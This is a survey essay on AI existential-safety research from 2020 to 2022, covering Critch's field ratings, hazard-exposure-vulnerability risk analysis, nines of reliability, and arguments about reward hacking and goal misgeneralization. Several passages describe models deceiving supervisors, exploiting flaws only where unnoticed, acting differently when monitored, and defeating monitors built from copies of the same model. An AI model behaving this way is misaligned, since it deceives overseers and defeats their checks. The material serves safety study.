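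Critch and Krueger reported concerns that the preference learning methods of 2020 would not capture preferences in enough detail to direct a system close to prepotence. To help with existential safety, research would therefore need to concentrate on methods that might scale. A side effect of preference learning is that a system that knows exactly what people want could exploit them, satisfying their short-term wishes to win their trust and then using that trust in ways they would regret. Critch and Krueger suggested using preference learning only together with methods that make a system act on the preferences it has learned. This protects the person whose preferences the system serves more than it protects someone whose preferences an advertiser's system is studying.

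### Critch's ten scores

The *Alignment Newsletter* left the research directions out of its summary of ARCHES because they would have made it too long, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *AI research considerations for human existential safety*. On 19 November 2020 Critch published a shorter and much more opinionated guide, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored ten existing fields out of 10 on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much contributions to a field would aid existential safety, allowing for other uses people would make of them. Educational value is how much a researcher with that goal would learn from the field. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary, however fashionable the field might be.

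| Field | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
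| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

"Zero" means the simplest version of the problem involves no humans. Agent foundations is the theory of agents and their decisions. Computational social choice uses algorithms to turn individuals' views into group decisions. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had hardly considered other researchers' judgment. He also used a broader definition of existential safety than ARCHES did, which includes risks morally comparable to extinction.

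Out-of-distribution robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Critch gave it 1/10 because he expected companies to use any progress mainly to release products sooner. He added that researchers in the field rarely think at length about society, and that as a group they therefore fail to see the consequences of what they help build.

Critch gave preference learning 1/10 for a similar reason. He thought its most likely use was to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. He judged alignment research in general similarly, because he thought it would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He considered two ways alignment might still help. It could serve as a metaphor for aligning AI's global effects with human survival, but the metaphor leaves out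 interactions among many systems. Someone could also use an aligned system to make the world safe, but he considered that close to taking over the world.

Critch gave the two 8/10 scores to interpretability and accountability, which he thought would make AI easier to govern. Interpretability would help developers judge their own systems and help outsiders hold developers responsible. Its most important use might be to let rival institutions and countries see enough of each other's AI to cooperate. He hoped accountability research would lead researchers who disliked opaque software to object to opaque companies. Drug companies need certification before they can make synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety procedures, and undergo outside audits, but Critch wrote that in 2020 virtually no public rules stopped a technology company from developing a dangerous algorithm in a private laboratory.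 Accountability's low educational score reflects how little technical work existed in the field.

These scores are not entirely consistent. Critch marked robustness down heavily because of commercial demand, but he also expected companies to want interpretability to speed up their product development. He acknowledged that he might become less enthusiastic if the field turned toward commercial or military goals. In ARCHES, he and Krueger had given the same acceleration as the main danger of transparency research. Interpretability's high score therefore depends on its benefits for governance outweighing that danger, which Critch asserted but did not measure.

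### Governance demands

Critch used "governance demands" for social and political pressure on AI technology to have or avoid certain effects on society, such as demands that it be fair or that it not cause extinction. He thought computer scientists could do most for existential safety in three steps:

1. Anticipate the demands that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years.
2. Legitimize them by showing in advance that developers can meet them.
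3. Fulfill them by supplying the methods.

The second step matters because lawmakers rarely require what looks impossible. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic when the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away than when they already exist or are a year away. Critch warned researchers not to exaggerate their solutions, since false claims would make people distrust later claims of feasibility. Fairness and interpretability research met demands that people were already making. He thought computational social choice was even more important, because it would meet a demand he expected people to make later.

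Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, questioned the second step in a comment on Critch's post. Medical companies whose products contain AI already had to document their development and quality checks, and regulators could audit the records and block a sale. Governments could impose the same rules on other AI developers without any new research, so he did not think missing technology was holding oversight back. This objection is strong for rules about procedure but weaker for rules about results, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests without knowing whether the tests detect deception.

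Daniel Filan objected that some demands are unjust or do little for existential safety. Established companies, for example, may capture a regulator and get lenient rules for themselves and strict ones for newcomers. He also criticized Critch's praise for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Critch replied that he valued the law because it had started governments deciding what companies' systems may reason about. He said he valued fairness research because people fight less when things are fairer. He agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands, which means they have to judge which demands are legitimate.

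Rohin Shah used Critch's mechanism to defend the fields with the lowest scores. He wrote that most demands will be for AI systems to have some loosely defined property. To meet such a demand, developers must first train a system toward that property, which is close to preference learning, and then make sure the property holds in new situations, which is robustness. He expected this combination to ensure within a decade that language systems almost never trick people into thinking they are human. Critch did not reply to Holtman or Shah in the thread.

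### One million safe operations

While discussing agent foundations, Critch gave a calculation that also bears on robustness. He listed kinds of operations that will each happen at least a million times, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system, or one AI system upgrading another. If these operations must never cause a disaster, he wrote, people need to be at least 99.99994% sure that each one is safe, on average, to be just 55% sure that all million will be.

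This is correct. A 99.99994% chance of safety leaves a failure chance of 0.0000006, and

0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ *e*^−0.6 ≈ 0.549,

or about 55%. The multiplication assumes either that the operations are independent or that each probability takes for granted that the earlier operations were safe. Without that assumption, the requirement can be much looser. If all million operations use the same software, and it is either entirely safe or certain to fail, being 55% sure of the software is enough.

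Critch made a mistake in a second calculation, which concerns accumulating harms such as pollution. He wrote that to keep a million operations from causing 100 units of harm, each may cause at most 0.00001 units on average. The correct figure is 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0001, ten times as much. The error does not affect his point that tiny harms add up.

He then asked how anyone could know that an operation that was safe 1,000 times in a controlled setting would be safe a million times. Even if the setting stays the same, 1,000 successes give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 5,000 times the rate in his example. In practice the setting does change, and Critch called this a special case of the out-of-distribution problem.

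### Does robustness research make AI safer?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that Critch had recommended, addressed this point in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that testing a property during training and ensuring that it holds afterward is basically the goal of robustness research, so he could not see why the field deserved such a low score. He suspected Critch was assuming that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, in which case research would change the release date but not the reliability of the released product.

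Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, they might release a product when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches some level. Critch later replied that he had more or less assumed the fixed standard. He thought reliability mattered so much more than anything else in decisions about real-world technology that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. He said robustness research would contribute little directly to humanity's long-term fate, but he wasn't telling people to fear it or avoid discussing it.

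A hypothetical product illustrates their disagreement. It starts at zero in both reliability and speed and gains one point a month in each. Research then doubles its monthly gain in reliability to two points.

| Rule for release | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | Month 5, reliability 5 | Month 2.5, reliability 5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 | Month 5, reliability 5 | Month 3.3, reliability 6.7 |

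The product comes out earlier under both rules, but it is more reliable only under Christiano's. Even if he was right about how companies decide, the research helps on balance only if the extra reliability is worth more than the time lost by releasing earlier. Neither of them offered evidence about how companies decide.

A commenter who used the name Nisan said that a product might pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits without being aligned well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Nisan also suggested that better alignment techniques could legitimize a demand that companies stop making products that do things literally no one wants. If so, technical progress can raise the standard for release. This is the best argument against the two scores of 1/10, because it relies on the same mechanism that Critch used to justify the high scores.

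Christiano also rejected the idea that alignment helps only as a metaphor or through a takeover. He argued that AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants, and that developers who can control what their systems try to do can reduce that risk directly. He thought aligned systems might also help people negotiate agreements. Critch answered that giving everyone a more capable assistant does not automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome.

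### Would companies solve the single/single problems anyway?

Critch's low scores depend on his expectation that companies will solve the single/single problems for profit. In the September 2020 podcast interview, he had said that they had strong incentives to do so. Shah, responding in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from systems that don't try to do what people want, if nobody concerned with the long-term future worked to prevent it. He was inclined to give the risks from many interacting systems a similar probability. The effective altruism movement was putting perhaps 10 to 100 times as much effort into the first problem, which was a reason to work on the second. But he thought that each unit of work would achieve more on the first, and that technical research had done little to solve problems of the second kind in the past. He was unsure which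 to recommend to someone with technical skills.

Krueger must have written another comment on the same issue, since the commenter wrote "as an author" of ARCHES and disagreed with Critch by name. He did not expect economic incentives to solve single/single delegation "well-enough, soon enough". Someone who referred to "my 10%", evidently Shah, replied that the estimate came from exactly this concern. Critch and Krueger had declined to rank their 29 directions in ARCHES, and would probably have had trouble agreeing on a ranking.

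## 2021 and 2022: ML safety problems and methods from industrial safety

In September 2021, a little over a year after ARCHES, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented a much shorter list of problems, sorted into four areas, and suggested research that people could start within a few years. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the new paper revised and expanded that set of problems with five years of hindsight.

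"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) defined ML safety as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare but extreme events. The paper gave several reasons not to delay safety research. A report for the US Department of Defense on buying aircraft had estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. Programmers also can't fix a trained model's errors by changing a few lines of code, as they can with ordinary software. And competition encourages shortcuts. Boeing, for example, made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

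### Four areas of ML safety

Robustness is the ability to withstand attacks and unusual events. One difficulty is the variety of the real world. A self-driving car has to obey a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, but ignore one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. Huge amounts of driving data had not solved this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested benchmarks with changes drastic enough to greatly reduce accuracy, including simulated events that would challenge people too.

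Monitoring means detecting hazards and inspecting models. A model with a backdoor, also called a trojan, behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, a face recognition system that guards a building might admit anyone who wears a certain piece of jewelry. An attacker can create a backdoor by posting a few altered images where developers collect training data. To test detection methods, some researchers can plant backdoors in models while others use the methods to look for them.

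The paper uses "alignment" to mean building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Values such as well-being are hard to measure, so developers use measurable proxies, which a system may learn to exploit. To illustrate this, the paper retells the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. When one neural network scores another's behavior, as in RLHF, training pushes the second toward behavior that the first mistakenly scores highly. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to treat the second network as an attacker and regularly test the first for loopholes.

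Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where people develop and use AI, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by political leaders. A forecasting system might help leaders in a crisis. Researchers could test one by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and having it predict what came next. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that leaders might rely too much on such a system.

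Three of the four rows in ARCHES's grid dealt with several people, several AI systems or both. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned cooperation only as a possible future part of systemic safety.

### Why the 2021 paper avoided the word "existential"

Several of the dangers in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* come from the literature on existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed AI agents that seek power and models that deceive people because deception earns approval. They described digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a researcher's program was monitoring them. But the word "existential" appears only in the list of references, in the title of ARCHES. They summarized ARCHES as an extensive commentary on research directions that also considers multiple stakeholders, without mentioning that it was about human extinction. An appendix rates problems partly by whether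 working on them would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes", which is close to a definition of existential risk.

This was at least partly deliberate. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside covered many of the same problems in the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series for readers already concerned about existential risk. They explained that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

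Critch and Krueger had only guessed at why researchers kept quiet about the subject, whereas Hendrycks acknowledged tailoring a prominent paper to its readers. His explanation is good evidence of what he expected from academics, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted, and his three co-authors did not sign it. The omission also meant that a student who took up backdoor detection after reading the paper would have had plenty of reason to protect a building's front door, but less reason to ask whether the same method would catch a model hiding its own plans.

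### Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Nine months later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) put existential risk in the title of their paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. The paper used the usual definition, which includes futures that ARCHES had set aside because humans survive in them. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that rare but severe risks deserve preparation, as COVID-19 had shown, without claiming that catastrophe was likely. They wrote that many people thought the probability low, with some estimates in single-digit percentages for the next century.

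"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" argues that AI safety research lacked a grounded way to discuss risk, and borrows one from engineers who work on chemical plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems. It also covers how to influence future systems and how to avoid capabilities externalities (safety work that also makes AI more capable), and it includes a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for researchers writing safety papers.

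A hazard is a source of danger that could cause harm. For any one hazard, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and widespread a source of danger is. Exposure is how far people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

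Hendrycks and Mazeika said that the "×" in the formula only indicates that the factors interact, and they supplied no units or scales. Researchers therefore cannot use the formula to calculate that a method halves existential risk. It is more useful as a checklist, because it prompts a researcher who has thought only about the hazard to consider the other two terms.

Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces hazards from the model itself. Systemic safety can reduce all three in the wider system. The appendix to the 2021 paper illustrates this with a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor represents systemic safety, and a warning sign that people heed represents monitoring. A young adult, who is less likely than an elderly person to be badly hurt in a fall, represents a robust system. The appendix has no wet-floor example for alignment, but a floor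 that stays rough when wet would fit.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also gave a version of the formula that divides the risk by people's ability to cope. They reasoned that people who lost control of a powerful AI might have zero ability to cope, and concluded that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is "limitlessly great". This takes the notional formula too literally. Dividing by zero would make every existential risk infinite, however improbable, so a safety measure that cut the probability by 90% would not appear to reduce the risk.

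### Nines of reliability

They had a more useful way to express such improvements, which they took from the mathematician Terence Tao's *Nines of safety* (2021). If something succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
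| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

Each additional nine divides the chance of failure by ten. Tao pointed out that the number of nines also depends on how many people face a risk and for how long. A machine that is safe on 99.99% of days has four nines per day but, if the days are independent, only about 1.4 per year. Similarly, in Critch's calculation about a million operations, each operation needed about 6.2 nines for the whole million to have a 55% chance of safety, or about a third of a nine.

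Hendrycks and Mazeika claimed that one more nine would make civilization last ten times as long on average. They assumed a Poisson process, in which the chance of a catastrophe doesn't depend on how long people have already survived. If λ is the expected number of catastrophes per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. A yearly risk of 1% (two nines) gives an average wait of about 100 years, and 0.1% (three nines) gives about 1,000, so the claim is correct for small yearly risks.

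It also requires the extra nine to apply to every cause of existential catastrophe. If AI poses a yearly risk of 1% and everything else adds 0.5%, cutting the AI risk to 0.1% lowers the total from 1.5% to 0.6%. The average wait for a catastrophe then becomes 2.5 times as long, rising from 67 years to 167.

The assumption of a constant risk matters even more. Many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come during a single transition to very powerful systems. If humanity has to get through that transition only once, a second nine raises its chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which makes its expected future only 10% longer. A third nine adds only 0.9 percentage points to its chance of survival. Additional nines then have steeply diminishing returns, contrary to what Hendrycks and Mazeika argued from the Poisson result, though they did call their assumption of a constant risk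 simplistic.

### Safe design principles

Engineers in several industries rely on similar design principles, and Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that they could also make AI systems safer:

- Redundancy: similar components back each other up, so no single failure is enough to bring down the system.
- Defense in depth: several layers of protection cover for one another's weaknesses.
- Transparency: people can understand the system and reason about it.
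- Least privilege: each agent gets only the permissions and power that its task requires. An AI that books flights has no need to read the payroll.
- Loose coupling: a failure in one part doesn't spread quickly to others, which gives people time to react.
- Separation of duties: no single agent can control or misuse the whole system alone.
- Fail-safes: when something does go wrong, the system fails gracefully.

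They use defense in depth to argue for working on all four areas at once. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues pictured the areas as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other slices cover.

The protection depends on the holes being in different places. If three layers each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion times. *The Thousand Percent Solution* (2013), a blog post on very small probabilities, warns that events may be related and that testing for independence is as hard as calculating the original probability. If a company uses copies of one AI model to do a job, monitor the work and check the monitor, a single flaw could defeat all three layers, and in the worst case the company would believe it had nine nines of protection when it had three.

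### The case against a single root cause

Older methods of accident analysis work backward from a failure through a chain of events to a "root cause". Hendrycks and Mazeika, who drew heavily on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thought this left out too much. In complex systems, several causes combine and feed back on one another, so it is more useful to ask how each factor contributed. In Boeing's crashes, for example, unsafe design choices, commercial competition and pressure on inspectors all played a part, so correcting only the design would leave in place the conditions that produced it.

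They concluded that if accidents rarely have a single cause, it makes little sense to demand that every safety paper name the failure it will directly prevent. A researcher could work on a systemic factor, such as the cost of safety features, the computing power available to safety teams, the quality of leaders' judgment, or alarm fatigue, in which operators start to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Leveson had called safety culture, meaning the attitudes of a system's makers toward safety, "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

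The ARCHES decision tree, by contrast, assigns each unsurvivable deployment to exactly one type. Critch and Krueger treated development races and other social conditions separately, so the two approaches are compatible, but a reader who saw only the tree could think a team's misjudgment was the whole explanation. Hendrycks kept the systems view in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, whose chapter *Complex Systems* (Hendrycks, 2024) describes how interventions in such systems often have unintended side effects.

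Indirect benefits, however, are easy to claim. Almost any paper with "safety" in its title might improve safety culture a little, and a reviewer would struggle to prove otherwise. Hendrycks and Mazeika were right that requiring a direct link would exclude valuable work, but relaxing the requirement makes it harder to exclude work that has no effect.

### Eight speculative hazards

Hendrycks and Mazeika then listed eight ways in which AI might contribute to an existential catastrophe. They called all of them speculative.

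| Hazard | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | States or malicious individuals use AI for destruction, or an automated retaliation system sets off a war |
| Enfeeblement | People delegate so much that they lose their skills and then the ability to govern themselves |
| Eroded epistemics | Persuasive AI and personalized disinformation damage people's ability to reason and make decisions together |
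| Proxy misspecification | A powerful system pursues a flawed measure of human values to an extreme |
| Value lock-in | A small group uses AI to make its own values permanent, or society gets stuck in a bad arrangement |
| Emergent functionality | Models develop abilities or goals that their designers did not expect |
| Deception | A model misleads people because doing so helps it achieve its goals |
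| Power-seeking behavior | Agents acquire power because power helps with many different goals |

Hendrycks and Mazeika's list includes weapons that people develop with AI's help, which ARCHES had left out. Both papers include enfeeblement, but in ARCHES it makes extinction more likely, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika thought permanent dependence could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Some of the hazards already had small-scale examples. Companies had trained recommendation systems to increase clicks and viewing time, which often conflict with users' well-being. Volkswagen had programmed engines to reduce emissions only during tests, and Hendrycks and Mazeika thought an AI agent might likewise change its behavior when someone was monitoring it. They compared goals that shift inside a system to company departments that gain power and pursue their own aims at the company's expense. An agent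 that splits a long task into smaller goals might have the same problem.

The paper's evidence for weaponization included drug discovery software that had generated possible chemical weapons. Its appendix wrongly credits this to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The article cited in the appendix is about AI for drug discovery.

These examples make the mechanisms plausible at a small scale, but they provide little evidence about whether any of them could permanently damage humanity. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave no probabilities for individual hazards. The hazards also overlap. An agent might deceive people to gain power in pursuit of a flawed proxy, so adding up eight separate risks would count some futures several times.

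### Influencing systems that do not exist yet

Researchers in 2022 could not test the systems that worried them most. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared them to people saving for retirement without knowing what their lives will be like in 40 years. They described five ways present research could help.

Research could improve the field's understanding, for instance by creating benchmarks or showing that a popular idea is a dead end. It could also improve safety culture by making concern about safety normal. Developers could also build in safety early. The designers of the first internet protocols didn't do this, which still causes problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika repeated an estimate, from a 1984 report on aircraft, that 75% of critical safety decisions come early in development. Aircraft can stay in service for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models much more often. They therefore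 have more chances to correct a bad choice, unless they carry it over from one model to the next.

Research could also make harmful behavior by people or AIs more difficult, because each vulnerability that researchers remove makes an attack harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought this more realistic than looking for a perfect solution. Finally, research could prepare for a crisis. They quoted the economist Milton Friedman, who believed that people in a crisis turn to whatever ideas are "lying around". A safety method might quickly become law after a serious accident, but not if it still needed ten years of work.

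### Twelve problems, rated

Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated 12 research problems from one to three on importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how little work others are doing), and tractability (how much progress more effort would bring). They called the ratings rough estimates that would probably change.

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
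|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attempts to cause errors) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection (noticing unfamiliar inputs or behavior) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty (models that express well how sure they are) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Trojans (finding hidden behavior) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
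| Alignment | Honest AI (models that assert only what they hold to be true) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Power aversion (models that avoid unnecessary power) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making (models that understand ethics and act on it) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 |
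| Systemic safety | ML for improving epistemics (helping leaders forecast and decide) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI (helping AI systems and people cooperate) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the 12 problems have the highest rating for importance, so most of the differences between problems come from the other two factors. The importance ratings were not fixed, since adversarial robustness had only two points for importance in the appendix to the 2021 paper.

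Transparency shares the lowest total with interpretable uncertainty, although Critch had given interpretability one of his highest scores for helpfulness in 2020. Hendrycks and Woodside agreed that transparency was important but rated it low on the other factors, because it already had a large community and plenty of funding yet had failed to meet its own goals, such as finding a function that someone else had planted in a model. Critch had given more weight to what success would do for governance.

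The disagreement over robustness is more direct. Critch expected companies to improve it for their own reasons, and gave research on robustness to unfamiliar conditions 1/10 for helpfulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika were concerned with the related problem of robustness to attack, for a reason that doesn't depend on when companies release their products. Developers may one day train a powerful AI to score well on a second model that estimates human values. If the second model has errors, the powerful AI could find and exploit them. Making the second model more accurate would not necessarily make it safe, because a search for errors can concentrate on the few that remain. Hendrycks and Woodside also noted that more capable models were barely better at resisting attacks, and that no model could match people's robustness even on a very simple set of handwritten digits.

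### Anomaly detection as an example

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied their vocabulary to anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behavior unlike any a system has encountered before. In the risk formula, it mainly reduces exposure, because operators can react to a hazard before it grows. It can add nines of reliability by catching unusual behavior early. It is also one layer in defense in depth and can trigger a fail-safe, such as handing a decision to a person. Better detectors raise fewer false alarms, which reduces alarm fatigue.

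"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" listed anomaly detection as a possible help against four of its eight hazards: weaponization, proxy misspecification, emergent functionality and deception. For example, a detector might reveal that someone was using an AI for weapons research, or that a model had acquired a new ability. Anomaly detection also fits the paper's ideas about long-term influence, because researchers can measure their progress and had already started on the problem, and the methods might be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require in a crisis.

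The example shows that the vocabulary can connect an ordinary research topic to an existential risk in a few sentences, but it is weaker evidence that the connection would hold. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognize random noise as unusual, yet the paper's appendix gave the problem three points for tractability, the highest rating, defined as having "obvious low-hanging fruit". Hendrycks and Woodside called the task one of the hardest in image understanding. The 2022 rating of two seems more reasonable.

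Hendrycks and Woodside also collected objections. Detecting a rogue AI does no good if people can no longer stop it. Detection does not make a system more inclined to be honest, and it could help a totalitarian government as well as a careful laboratory. And because an anomaly detector looks for departures from what is normal, it might miss a model that had been quietly misleading people throughout its training.

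### A risk without an accident record

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that their concepts had "withstood the test of time across dozens of industries" and had let people run dangerous systems without catastrophes. One of the two books they cited for this was Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, an odd choice because Perrow expected such systems to fail catastrophically eventually. The 2021 paper mentions Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the space shuttle Challenger, and repeats a saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood". Many industries became safer by investigating their accidents, which would be impossible after human extinction.

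Engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* of a history of nuclear safety describes how Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, set out to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident before one had happened. He proposed calculating the probabilities of chains of component failures that could lead to disaster. This approach is promising when engineers can test each component and know how the components fit together. AI researchers can measure how often a detector finds a trojan they planted. But, as Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged, real deception might be hidden very differently, so the measured rate might be the wrong one to use in such a calculation.

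Leveson's own work contains a warning about such numbers. *Risk Estimation and the Therac-25 Accidents* (2020) quotes a 1993 article by Leveson and Clark Turner about a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses after bad engineering and mistaken risk analysis. The article includes a remark by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who compared risk data to a captured spy who will say anything under torture. Nines help explain why a small chance of failure matters, but a claim that an AI system had six nines of protection against causing extinction would deserve the same suspicion as those risk assessments.

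The design principles transfer better to AI because they don't depend on accident statistics. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do, however often it fails. But a deceptive AI might try to evade safety inspections, unlike a chemical leak. Computer security is a closer model for that problem, and Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed from it when they proposed raising the cost of attacks.

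In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not worked for software, and that software methods would probably not work for machine learning. The warning applies mostly to techniques for finding technical faults. Tired operators, tight deadlines and underfunded safety teams cause trouble in an AI company much as they do in a chemical plant, so industry's lessons about organizations should remain useful as long as people run the systems, but will become less useful if companies hand more of that work to AI.

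A record of near misses, which the most reliable organizations already study, may be the best substitute for a record of accidents. Researchers could learn from a model that tried and failed to evade a monitor, without waiting for one that succeeded. This would work for dangers that first appear in a weak or clumsy form, but not for a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

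## 2022: Arguments from how AI systems are trained

Hendrycks and Mazeika listed deception and power-seeking among their speculative hazards but said little about why ordinary training would produce either. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann tried to explain why in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which first appeared in August 2022. They objected that earlier arguments for the risk relied on abstract concepts from older kinds of AI, or discussed neural networks only informally. A machine learning researcher could fairly ask whether those arguments applied to the systems people were building.

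Ngo and colleagues considered what could happen if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by training a large network on text and possibly images, then using RLHF to make it good at many kinds of work on a computer. They assumed that this method would eventually produce AGI and, for simplicity, that training would end before deployment. They argued that without substantial effort to prevent it, the system could learn to deceive its supervisors, pursue the wrong goals and seek power. ARCHES had tried not to assume that a dangerous AI would behave like an agent with goals, whereas Ngo and colleagues tried to show how training could create those goals.

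### Reward hacking and situational awareness

A reward is misspecified to the extent that it differs from what the designer wants. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting the difference. Of the steps in the argument, reward hacking had the best evidence in 2022. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. Language models trained with RLHF had also produced text that the reward model scored very highly but human raters scored badly.

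Situational awareness is a model's ability to identify which of its knowledge applies to itself and its circumstances and use that knowledge when choosing actions. The term does not imply consciousness. A model with a high degree of it could use its knowledge that people score its answers and tend to miss certain mistakes. Evidence that models had this ability was thin, and when Perez and colleagues asked models about their own design and training in 2022, the results were inconclusive. Ngo and colleagues relied more on an argument about what training rewards. A model that can predict what it knows will give better-calibrated answers, and one that can predict what people usually want from an AI will follow requests better, so RLHF should reward both abilities.

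In "situationally-aware reward hacking", a model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will notice. It might agree with a rater's stated opinions, or give false answers only when existing interpretability tools cannot expose them. Penalties may worsen the problem, because each one also teaches the model which misbehavior goes unnoticed. Developers who see fewer violations can't tell whether the model is misbehaving less or hiding it better.

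### Goals that generalize badly

A model can fail in two ways when conditions differ from those in training. It may become incompetent, which Ngo and colleagues called capability misgeneralization, or it may competently pursue an unintended goal, which is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the agent was tested with more keys than boxes, it still skillfully collected keys it didn't need. Improving a model's predictions should reduce capability misgeneralization, but it can make goal misgeneralization worse because the model gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

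A model plans toward an "internally-represented goal" if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, does this explicitly. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and compares them using a learned model of the reward. Most neural networks have no separate component for planning, but Guez and colleagues (2019) found evidence that planning can emerge without one. Ngo and colleagues left open how much existing networks planned in this way, but they expected it to become much more common because planning makes efficient use of limited data.

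The main concern in "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" was "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations. The paper's main example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and which also followed them in French. This is good evidence that a learned tendency can spread well beyond the training examples, but much weaker evidence that a model will pursue an aim for years.

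Ngo and colleagues used a rule of thumb to predict which goals a model would learn: training favors goals that correlate consistently with reward. They gave three ways a bad goal could correlate with reward in this way.

- Raters may make the same mistake on many tasks. If they often reward false answers that sound right, being convincing earns more than being truthful.
- The goal may concern the feedback mechanism, such as the number that a supervisor records. Raising that number pays off on every task, even if the designers specified the reward perfectly.
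- Something else may happen to accompany reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself.

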